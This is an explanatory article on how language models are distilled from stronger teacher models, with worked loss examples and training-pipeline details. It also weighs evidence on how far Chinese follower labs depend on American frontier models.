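# How far cheaper AI models depend on the frontier models they learn from

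## How one model is trained on another's outputs

A large language model is a program that continues text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers used to compute those probabilities. Training is usually very expensive for frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. Many cheaper models gained part of their ability by being trained on the outputs of a stronger model, which researchers call distillation. The stronger model is called the teacher, and the model being trained is called the student.

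Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones, because the smaller ones cost less to run. Follower labs, the developers whose best models trail the frontier, often use other companies' models as teachers, which causes disputes. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have accused Chinese competitors of taking outputs without permission. How much follower labs depend on those teachers is determined partly by what the student's developer can see of the teacher and at which stage of training the teacher helps.

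### Matching the teacher's probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the term "distillation" and built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean worked with image and speech classifiers at Google, where the best system was often an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, and was too slow to offer to large numbers of users. They noticed that the probabilities a trained classifier gives to wrong answers contain information. Given a photograph of a BMW, a good classifier gives "garbage truck" a small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, information that the label "BMW" alone doesn't contain.

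A language model is a classifier in the same sense, with the next token as the class. For each token $a$ it computes a raw score, the logit $z_a$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_a = \frac{\exp(z_a/\tau)}{\sum_b \exp(z_b/\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, normally 1; a higher value flattens the distribution. Ordinary training takes as its target the token that actually came next in the text, with probability 1 for that token and 0 for all others. Distillation puts the teacher's whole distribution in its place. The loss at one position, in the form that Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give for language models, is

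$$L = -\tau^2 \sum_a p^{T}_a \log p^{S}_a$$

where $p^T$ and $p^S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, both at temperature $\tau$. The loss is lowest when the two distributions agree. The factor $\tau^2$ makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures. After training, the student goes back to a temperature of 1. Where the true next token is known, developers can mix this loss with the ordinary one, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels.

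In this example, a teacher and a half-trained student complete the prompt "The capital of Australia is" from a vocabulary of three tokens. The teacher's logits are 4, 2 and 0, and the student's are 2, 1 and 1. The "push" in the table is how strongly, and in which direction, one training example moves each of the student's logits.

| | Canberra | Sydney | soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability ($\tau$ = 1) | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
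| Student's probability ($\tau$ = 1) | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| Push from the correct token alone | +0.424 | −0.212 | −0.212 |
| Push from the teacher, $\tau$ = 1 | +0.291 | −0.095 | −0.196 |
| Push from the teacher, $\tau$ = 2 | +0.427 | −0.059 | −0.368 |

At $\tau$ = 1 the loss is −(0.867 log 0.576 + 0.117 log 0.212 + 0.016 log 0.212), or 0.685. A perfect copy of the teacher would still score 0.441, because the teacher is not certain. The remaining 0.244 is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, which training can remove. Training on the correct token alone pushes "Sydney" and "soup" down equally. Training on the teacher's probabilities pushes "soup" down about twice as hard as "Sydney" at $\tau$ = 1 and about six times as hard at $\tau$ = 2, so the student can learn from a single example that Sydney is the more plausible mistake.

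Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the examples used for distillation, so the smaller network could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities that the large network assigned to "3" for other digits. It still classified 877 of the 1,010 test 3s (87%) correctly. That rose to 98.6% when the researchers increased its built-in bias towards answering "3", but they used the test set to choose the size of the increase, which inflates the result.

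### Learning from text alone

A developer needs the teacher's parameters or its owner's help to get probabilities over the whole vocabulary. An outside customer of a closed model normally has neither. The customer sends a prompt through an API, the interface by which programs reach a hosted model, and gets text back. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, points out in the Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation in the original sense is impossible with only this access. He would rather describe what people now call distillation as training a weaker model on synthetic data, meaning text from a stronger one.

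Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, developed this method for machine translation. They trained a teacher model, had it translate every sentence in the training set, and kept the best translation a search could find for each. They then trained the student on those translations with the ordinary loss, as though a human had written them. For today's language models, the same procedure is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on teacher outputs. The examples often include a reasoning trace, the working a model writes out before its final answer, though providers of closed models now mostly hide it.

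A single output represents only a small part of what the teacher could have written. In Kim and Rush's experiments, one translation accounted for an average of 1.3% of the teacher's total probability for German to English and 2.3% for Thai to English. Their best student still came close to the teacher's quality and ran ten times faster.

Part of the explanation is that sampled text and full probabilities train the student towards the same result. If a developer draws answers from the teacher at random, the average loss over many draws is the loss that the full distribution would give, as Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* notes. In the example above, a student trained on enough sampled answers would see "Canberra" 87 times in 100 and learn the same probabilities as it would from the full distribution. But it would need many more answers, because "Soup" comes up only about once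 in 63 draws, while the full distribution gives its probability in a single example. The problem is worse in long answers, because two samples soon diverge and the developer sees only one draw from most contexts.

Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, put rates on the difference. Let there be $S$ possible inputs, $A$ possible labels (tokens, here) and $n$ samples from the teacher. In the worst case, and up to constants and logarithmic factors, the distance between student and teacher shrinks as follows:

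- with the sampled label only, as $\sqrt{SA/n}$
- with the label and the teacher's probability for it, as $SA/n$
- with the full distribution, as $S/n$

To cut the error to a tenth, a developer with text alone needs a hundred times as many samples, while one with full probabilities needs ten times as many. With full probabilities, the rate at which the error falls also doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary. These results assume a learner that learns about each input separately, which language models don't do, so they are not estimates of actual savings. Zhao and Zhu also show that labels alone can approach the faster rate when the teacher is nearly certain of its answer. Training on text alone therefore probably loses little in the many places where the next token is nearly certain, and loses the most where several continuations are plausible.

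### The student writes, the teacher scores

Both methods share a weakness when the student is trained on text it did not write. In use, each token the student produces becomes part of the context for the next. A strong teacher's text rarely contains the student's typical mistakes, so the student does not learn how to continue after making one. An early mistake leaves it with an unfamiliar context, where further mistakes are more likely. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) describe this cascade in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* and borrow a remedy from robotics, in which the learner acts and the expert comments on what it did.

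In on-policy distillation the student writes an answer to a prompt. The teacher then processes that answer and computes, at each position, the probability it would have given to the token the student chose. This takes one pass through the teacher, which generates nothing. Training then makes the tokens that the teacher rates above the student's own estimate more likely, and the others less likely. In the version of Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, the score for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. In the three-token example "Canberra" scores +0.41, "Sydney" −0.59 and "soup" −2.59. Averaged over the student's own choices, with the sign reversed, this gives 0.44, the reverse KL divergence:

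$$\mathrm{KL}(p^{S}\,\|\,p^{T}) = \sum_a p^{S}_a \log \frac{p^{S}_a}{p^{T}_a}$$

The 0.244 computed earlier was the forward divergence, which has the teacher's distribution in front. The distribution in front sets the weights. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it mostly penalizes the student for neglecting something the teacher would write. Reverse KL uses the student's probability instead, which penalizes writing what the teacher would not. Both are zero if the student copies the teacher exactly, but a small student usually can't. Suppose a teacher solves a kind of problem by algebra half the time and by a diagram the other half, and the student lacks the capacity to do both well. Forward KL makes the student spread its probability over the two methods, and some of that lands on muddled mixtures the teacher would almost never produce, while reverse KL lets it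 settle on one method.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the student's outputs became less diverse as they moved from forward towards reverse KL divergence, and that the best choice depended on the task. They also used forward KL on text that the student had written, so the choice of divergence is separate from the choice of whose text to use. Much of the recent work pairs student-written text with reverse KL.

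Thinking Machines Lab gives an example of what token-by-token scoring detects. A small student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic, when the right answer was zero because the ice melts. The teacher gave its heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the earlier tokens. An automatic check of the answer would have marked the whole attempt wrong without showing where the reasoning went wrong.

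On-policy distillation can only reward useful ideas that the student already produces, so Thinking Machines Lab first fine-tunes its students on teacher-written text. The method also needs the teacher's token probabilities for text the student wrote. Thinking Machines Lab uses the probability of each written token, while *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses the probabilities of the top 16 tokens at each position. Neither approach works with an API that returns only text. The technique can cost much less than reinforcement learning, and it has spread quickly among developers with access to these probabilities. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the makers of the Chinese model families Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the technique's users.

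### Where teacher outputs enter training

Few developers publish what goes into their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of developing a 32-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. Olmo 3 learned to predict the next token over about 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, academic papers and code. It made little use of teacher models at this stage, but some companies distil even during pretraining, by training on a larger model's full probabilities for the next token. Busbridge and colleagues give the Gemma, Gemini, Minitron and AFM families as examples.

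The next stage, mid-training, uses 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering. Much of this text comes from teacher models. Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rewrote mathematical web pages, and two closed OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, wrote reasoning traces. Traces from other models came from existing collections. Ettinger and colleagues tested an intermediate version of the mix with and without its reasoning traces and instruction examples. Leaving them out lowered the average score from 50.7 to 48.8 and the mathematics score from 48.7 to 43.1. Not all of that difference is due to the teachers, because some of the instruction examples came from templates built on older test sets.

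In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trained on about 2.25 million prompts with worked answers. Most of the reasoning traces came from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1, two open-weight models, which means anyone can download their parameters. Developers often call such a dataset a cold start when it is meant to get a model succeeding often enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

A shorter stage of preference tuning came next, with 200,000 pairs of answers. Training raised the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one. Qwen3 32B wrote the better answers, and a Qwen3 model about a fiftieth of its size wrote the worse ones. The team used pairs because further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's traces made the model worse, while training on the contrast between good and bad answers still improved it.

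The last stage was reinforcement learning on roughly 105,000 prompts. The model wrote its own attempts, and automatic checks rewarded the correct ones by comparing math results with known answers and running code against test cases. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Interconnects stresses that a teacher model can't supply the attempts, because the method works on the student's own text. A teacher can still grade them, as Qwen3 32B did for the open-ended chat answers.

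On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the model scored 66.2% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the imitation stage, 70.7% after preference tuning and 72.5% after reinforcement learning. A longer run of reinforcement learning later raised the score to 78.1%. The first score was taken after SFT, so these figures don't measure how much imitation contributed.

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, says he thinks follower labs generally use outside teachers mainly in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and mid-training, to seed reasoning behaviour. He doubts that anyone uses the strongest closed models as teachers during reinforcement learning, because they cost too much and using them to grade answers gives too small a gain. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher, he says. Lambert has worked on these pipelines himself,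 but he is inferring what Chinese labs do. Anthropic has claimed that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, though Lambert regards the scale as very small.

### Who owns the teacher

A developer that distils its own model has the parameters, so it can use every method above, and it needs nobody's permission. Anthropic says frontier labs routinely distil their own models, in a statement quoted by Interconnects. Ettinger and colleagues believe distillation from Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model is the main reason the company's small models beat their own 7-billion-parameter model on knowledge tests.

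A lab can also train on the outputs of someone else's open-weight model, as far as its licence allows. Full probabilities are available here too, and matching them is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. The Olmo team found a strong mathematics data set that Meta's Llama models had written, but the terms were more restrictive than the team wanted, so it had Qwen3 generate new text from the same instructions. In short test runs, the team detected no loss from the change. The original raised the score on a standard mathematics benchmark by 16.0 points and the replacement by 18.5, though the replacement was also the larger data set.

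The accusations are about output harvesting, in which a lab collects a closed model's outputs in bulk, against the provider's terms, to train its own model. The lab gets the text but not the model's probabilities. Anthropic alleges that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

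Ordinary use of a model is harder to distinguish from harvesting its outputs than that allegation suggests. For years, providers' terms have forbidden customers from training competing models on the outputs. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that academics and small open-model developers used to worry about these terms, but that the worry faded in late 2024. He knows of no action against any of them. Many openly documented data sets, including Olmo 3's, contain text from closed models.

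Views about the followers differ on three questions. The first is whether a follower acquires the teacher's abilities or mainly its manner of answering, with the abilities already there from pretraining. The second is whether the teacher's outputs replace computing power or research. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power. If that is right, a lab with enough chips could produce much of the same data itself, but if the outputs stand in for research the follower has not done, chips alone won't produce them. The third is what happens to a follower when a provider shuts off access or frontier models stop improving, and it has only open-weight models, the text it has already collected and its own reinforcement learning.

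## The view that follower labs depend on frontier models

American AI companies and national-security analysts often say that follower labs gain real abilities by learning from frontier models and would fall further behind without them. In October 2026, an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times compared China's labs to a water-skier pulled by the American frontier labs, mostly through distillation. The skier can briefly move faster than the boat but can't get past it, and slows down when the boat does.

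### The cost of search

A frontier lab has no stronger model to learn from, and developers have already used most of the text on the internet, so new skills increasingly come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. The Economist reports that American firms now spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

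Much of that computing power goes into failed attempts. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and writes 10,000 tokens each time. It will write 10 million tokens, on average, for each correct solution. It also learns little from the failures. In GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek uses, the model writes a group of answers to one question, and the weight of each answer in training is

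$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. When every answer in the group is wrong, none is better than average, so the model has nothing to reinforce. With groups of 16, the size DeepSeek used, that would happen 98.4% of the time on this problem.

Suppose that after training, the frontier model solves the problem in half of its attempts. A follower then needs about 20,000 tokens of the model's output to get a correct solution, 1/500 of what the search took. It can also learn from every token of the solution, while reinforcement learning gives one right-or-wrong signal per attempt. The reduction in tokens equals the ratio between the model's success rates before and after training, so it is largest for the skills that were hardest to find. Real searches waste less than in this example, because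 labs choose problems that the model can already solve some of the time, and what it learns on one problem helps with others.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes discovering how to reason, which takes massive computing power, from applying that reasoning, which a cheaper model can learn by fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes both steps. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, using 512 answers at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers, some up to 65,536 tokens long. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then taught smaller models with about 800,000 finished examples. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, similarly describes distillation as replacing an expensive discovery phase with a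 cheaper and faster imitation phase.

If this view is right, a follower's pace depends on the leader's, because a follower can't copy a solution that no frontier model has found. Each new frontier release gives followers more to copy. Anthropic alleges that when it released a new model during MiniMax's harvesting campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The benefits may also accumulate. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, argues that distillation gives a follower a better starting point for its next models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that distillation saves computing power, which Chinese labs are short of.

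The argument depends on a skill being visible in a model's outputs. Closed providers now mostly hide reasoning traces, so the argument is weaker for a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number. It is stronger for coding agents, models that edit files and run programs over many steps. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that most of these actions happen on the customer's own machine, so the customer can record them and check the code by running tests. Lambert, who doubts that distillation explains most of China's progress, agrees in Interconnects that Claude is now a much more valuable teacher of agentic behaviour than earlier versions were. He expects that advantage to shrink within months as other models improve.

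### Distillation against reinforcement learning on the same base

The best experiment supporting this view is also in the DeepSeek-R1 paper. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba. They trained one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science questions. They fine-tuned the other on outputs from R1, DeepSeek's best reasoning model at the time, without any reinforcement learning. The scores are percentages.

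| Test | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single answer | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, most common of many answers | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The distilled model won on every test. On AIME, its single-answer score was higher than the other model's majority-vote score. The gap was small only on MATH-500, where both models scored close to the maximum. Guo and colleagues concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the current limits may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Their conclusion is close to the water-skier argument, although supporters of that argument usually describe their company as a follower.

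The comparison doesn't give the two methods equal computing power. The reinforcement learning run probably used more on the 32B model than fine-tuning did, which makes the distilled model's result more impressive from a follower's position. But the comparison leaves out the computing power used to train R1, which the distilled model depends on. The two copies also trained on different questions, and the reinforcement learning copy started without any worked examples. DeepSeek gave R1 thousands of examples before reinforcement learning, so a fairer test would have given the 32B model a similar start.

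The teacher's size is a larger problem. R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 21 times as many as the student, so some of the student's advantage may come from R1's better pretraining rather than its reinforcement learning. The same paper shows that a follower with its own large base model can do well without a teacher's worked solutions. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter base, had no such solutions to imitate, and reached 77.9% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model. However, its pretraining data included web pages with answers that OpenAI's models had written, so it wasn't entirely independent of other companies' models. DeepSeek says it did not add these answers on purpose.

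R1 was also DeepSeek's own model, so the student could learn from its full reasoning traces. A lab that trains on a closed model's outputs usually doesn't get the full traces. The experiment supports the claim that a small model gains more from a strong teacher than from its own search, at least with the methods of January 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about a follower's largest model.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) further supports this view with tests on 7-billion-parameter models. To find out what each model could do even rarely, the researchers gave it up to 256 attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. They concluded that reinforcement learning was limited by the base model's abilities, while a model distilled from R1 went beyond them. If so, a follower whose base model lacks a skill would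 need a teacher to get it.

This result is hard to reconcile with the argument from the cost of search. If reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond its base, then frontier labs don't discover new skills that way either, and a student mainly inherits the teacher's better pretraining. Supporters can answer that making a one-in-a-thousand success reliable is in practice a discovery. They can also say that 7-billion-parameter models trained in 2025 may be a poor guide to frontier training, where labs spend far more on reinforcement learning, but that would also weaken the experiment as evidence for their side.

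### Estimates of the gap without distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that distillation gives competitors powerful capabilities much faster and more cheaply than independent development would, and that the rapid progress of the labs it accuses depends "in significant part" on American models. It does not estimate the time saved. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were substantial but that the company could not quantify them precisely. He described reinforcement learning as increasingly critical to staying ahead, and distillation as a way to extract its results. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox's requests for comment.

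Anthropic has an interest in this question because it competes with these labs and supports tighter controls on chip exports to China. In a policy paper about AI leadership in 2028, it forecasts that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The forecast assumes action against both distillation and evasion of the export controls, so it doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. The US government has made similar accusations, most recently in a statement from the FBI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA on September 8, 2026, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

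Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington has put a size on the effect. The Economist places Chinese AI about three to six months behind the best American models and reports his estimate that the gap could almost double without distillation. It doesn't explain his method. The likely source is a calculation by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank where Khan was working in August 2026, when Fist, Khan and colleagues published *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. ChinaTalk describes the IFP's calculation:

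1. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, an estimate that the IFP based partly on DeepSeek's R1 experiments.

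That leaves a gap of 6.5 months, which would double to 13 without distillation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured the gap directly and found that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average.

If every doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, a ratio of $R$ between the two sides gives a lead of

$$\text{lead} = 13 \times \frac{\log R}{\log 16} = 3.25 \times \log_2 R \ \text{months}$$

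On that assumption, 6.5 months equals two doublings, so distillation would help Chinese labs as much as quadrupling their computing power.

The 13-month figure is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years, while the IFP's figures imply about 11 months. At Astral Codex Ten's rate, a sixteenfold advantage gives a lead of 14 to 29 months. Chinese labs would then have made up 7 to 22 months of that lead, by distillation or other means.

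The 6.5-month figure is even less certain, so "almost double" is only a reasonable guess at the size of the effect. The R1 experiments used small students, complete reasoning traces and a teacher that the same company owned, and ChinaTalk calls this kind of evidence scarce. If computing power predicts a 13-month gap and the actual gap is seven, all the ways in which followers benefit from the leaders add up to six months. Yet ChinaTalk lists several besides distillation, including theft, published research, and training data and practice tasks that cost far less a few months after frontier labs first buy them. It also thinks the true gap is about two months longer than Epoch AI's figure, because American labs hold back their best models before release. That would reduce the total benefit to four months. Either followers would be more than 13 months behind on their own, or distillation is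 worth less than 6.5 months.

Others infer dependence from how regular the gap has been. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a consistent lag of a few months fits a cycle of distillation and release better than independent innovation. The lag has been less regular than that, ranging from four to 14 months in Epoch AI's figures. A steady lag could also arise without copying, because in the formula above the lead stays the same as long as the ratio of computing power does. Followers might also rebuild a frontier lab's ideas from published or leaked knowledge, a route that Epoch AI examines separately. Chris McGuire of CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, makes the broader claim that China is becoming more reliant on US technology just to stay six to eight months behind, but that technology includes chips as well as model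 outputs.

### Followers' own inventions

Copying may explain how a lab catches up, but it doesn't explain the lab's own inventions. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says Chinese labs lead the world in research on making models more efficient, and gives DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention as an example. This design stores a compressed record of the earlier text, so the model needs less memory to continue it. DeepSeek couldn't have learned the design by imitating Claude's or ChatGPT's answers, which don't reveal how the network is built. The Economist also grants that much of China's progress is homegrown. It notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, though that figure doesn't show how many work in China.

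Supporters of the dependence view reply that these inventions mostly make existing abilities cheaper. AI Under Heaven argues that they serve mainly to build products that imitate American ones. ChinaTalk argues that American innovations far outnumber them, and that Chinese inventions do little to close the gap because they spread to American labs too.

That reply works better against the idea that followers will overtake the leaders than against the idea that they can manage without them. On this view, followers depend on teachers because searching for solutions costs too much, but some of the followers' own inventions lower that cost. One of them is GRPO, which came from a DeepSeek researcher, Junxiao Song. The older method it replaced usually trains a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how well each answer will do. GRPO instead compares the answers in a group with one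 another, so it doesn't need the second model. American labs can use the same technique, so it doesn't necessarily narrow the gap, but it makes searching for solutions cheaper for a follower.

Some leaders of follower labs share the worry about imitation. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, warned in July 2024 that China would always be a follower if it did not become more original, and ByteDance's founder gave a similar reason for forbidding his staff to distill other companies' models. Both treated imitation as a strategy that a lab can give up. The water-skier comparison leaves that out, because a skier who lets go of the rope has no other source of power. ChinaTalk instead compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who rides close behind another to save effort. That cyclist would work harder alone and probably slow down, but would keep going.

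## The view that teacher outputs only give training a start

Nathan Lambert thinks followers would keep going without teachers because they use a teacher's text only to start training, in mid-training and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The follower then does most of the remaining training itself, using reinforcement learning on its own model's attempts. Lambert has argued this since February 2026, when he replied in Interconnects to Anthropic's accusations. Kevin Xu, who runs the investment firm Interconnected Capital and writes the newsletter Interconnected, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He thinks some labs distill because they are short of good data, which they could eventually get elsewhere.

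Both accept that distillation helps. In *The distillation panic* (Interconnects, May 2026), Lambert opposes broad restrictions on the practice. Such restrictions would hurt open-model developers like him.

### Why reinforcement learning needs the student's own text

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) assumes that the model being trained wrote the attempts, or that a very recent copy of it did. If the copy is slightly out of date, developers correct for the difference by weighting each token $y_t$ by a ratio:

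$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{writer}}(y_t)}$$

Researchers call text from another model "off-policy". The correction for it uses a ratio for each token, which is the probability that the current model gives the token divided by the probability that the model that wrote it gave. The correction works well while this ratio stays near 1. A different model often chooses words that the student would almost never write, so many ratios fall close to zero and the student learns almost nothing from those tokens. A closed API that returns only text doesn't provide the second probability.

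In practice, the attempts must come from a recent copy of the model being trained, so a teacher can't write them. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a reasoning model of that name, describes discarding any attempt written by a copy more than 40 training steps old. In the largest run, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips (84%) generated attempts and only 768 did the training.

Lambert's *How distillation is used today* (August 2026) concludes that distillation is becoming less important. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used to account for far more of a model's gains after pretraining. Now it is the first step in a longer process, in which the lab generates and filters more data and then runs extensive reinforcement learning. Interconnects lists the training stages of the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 in that order.

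However, a smaller share of the work doesn't have to mean less dependence. If reinforcement learning can't begin without worked examples, even a few are essential. The share isn't always small, either, since Olmo 3 already had most of its final AIME 2025 score after SFT. Lambert's argument therefore depends on whether a follower can replace the teacher's examples with something else.

### How a model can start without a teacher

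A developer with a pretrained model and a set of problems with known answers can produce the examples itself:

1. The model writes many attempts at each problem.
2. An automatic check compares the answers, and the developer keeps the correct attempts.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on them.
4. The improved model tries again and solves some problems that it failed before.
5. Once enough attempts succeed, the developer switches to RLVR.

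Suppose the model solves each of 10,000 problems in 2% of its attempts. With 64 attempts per problem, it makes 640,000 attempts and gets about 12,800 correct solutions, covering 73% of the problems. Suppose fine-tuning on these raises its success rate to 10%. The share of 16-attempt groups with at least one correct answer then rises from 28% to 81%, so much less of the reinforcement learning is wasted. Training without a teacher takes more computing power, because the model needed about 50 attempts for each correct solution and a good teacher could have written one in little more than one attempt.

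Real problems vary in difficulty, so the first rounds mostly produce solutions to the easy ones. A model can also reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, especially when it can guess, so Microsoft AI rewrote most of its multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones.

Microsoft used a version of this loop to restart training. When a reinforcement learning run collapsed, or a better base model became available, it fine-tuned a fresh checkpoint on about a million reasoning traces from the earlier run and continued from there. That many traces were enough to match the earlier model, and using many more risked narrowing the range of approaches the model would try. Traces from several late checkpoints worked better than traces from the last one alone, and a greater variety of problems helped more than extra solutions to the same problems.

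A lab that has trained one reasoning model therefore has a teacher for the next. The established follower labs all have such models already, so they wouldn't have to start from a bare pretrained model if they lost access to outside teachers.

### Two models that learned to reason from scratch

DeepSeek trained its January 2025 model R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without even the rounds of self-training. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for following a fixed format that separated the working from the answer. By the end of training, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of many answers to each problem. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, which did have a cold start, scored 79.8%.

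The cold start made a larger difference to how usable the model was. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English, and the model was weak at writing and general questions, which its training had not covered. DeepSeek produced some of the cleaner examples used to train R1 by having people edit R1-Zero's outputs, so even this step didn't need to rely entirely on another company's model.

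R1-Zero is good evidence that a strong base model can start reinforcement learning in mathematics without teacher outputs. But the base model could already solve about one in six AIME problems before that training began, so R1-Zero didn't test this in a domain where success was rare.

Microsoft also tried to avoid the answers from other companies' models that had ended up in R1-Zero's pretraining data. It pretrained its model on 30 trillion tokens, avoiding text generated by language models, and took its mid-training data from the same collection. By its account, reinforcement learning began from a checkpoint that had not been trained on any reasoning traces. The first prompts used DeepSeek's published R1-Zero instructions to reason before answering. Microsoft limited attempts to about 8,000 tokens at first and raised the limit in steps to 128,000 as the model improved. It trained separate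 specialists for science and mathematics, for coding agents, and for helpfulness and safety, then combined them by fine-tuning one model on their outputs. The combined model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025.

Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* says that a model that imitates a teacher stays tied to the teacher's design choices and struggles to adapt. It presents this as a principle rather than an experimental result. Microsoft AI also has a commercial reason to avoid outside teachers, since it markets the model to businesses as having traceable data.

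The model may have seen reasoning traces in its training data. The web pages Microsoft used run to September 2025, eight months after R1 made long traces freely available, and people have since posted such traces all over the internet. Microsoft excluded Hugging Face, where many AI data sets are published, and ran a detector for AI-written text. But it used the detector to remove whole domains with a lot of such text, so traces on mostly human-written sites could have remained. Even a few might matter, because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model shows only occasionally. This is less of a concern for R1-Zero. DeepSeek released its base model in December 2024, when long reasoning traces were still rare online because OpenAI hid those of o1, the first widely used reasoning model.

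Other models also helped in less direct ways. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B scored web pages about code for quality, and language models wrote some of the practice tasks and graded some of the answers. This helps much less than a set of worked solutions would, but it shows that the limits of distillation are hard to define. Interconnects raises a similar case, in which a developer uses a GPT model's outputs to train a small document-cleaning model and then trains a new model on the cleaned documents.

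Microsoft compared its model with Chinese models released around the same time, using the scores their developers had published. All figures are percentages.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 94.5 | 96.4 | – | 95.3 |
| HMMT February 2026 (mathematics) | 84.9 | 92.7 | 95.2 | 82.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.2 | 90.5 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
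| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 87.7 | 89.6 | 93.5 | – |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 52.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 58.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 46.0 | 66.7 | 67.9 | 69.0 |

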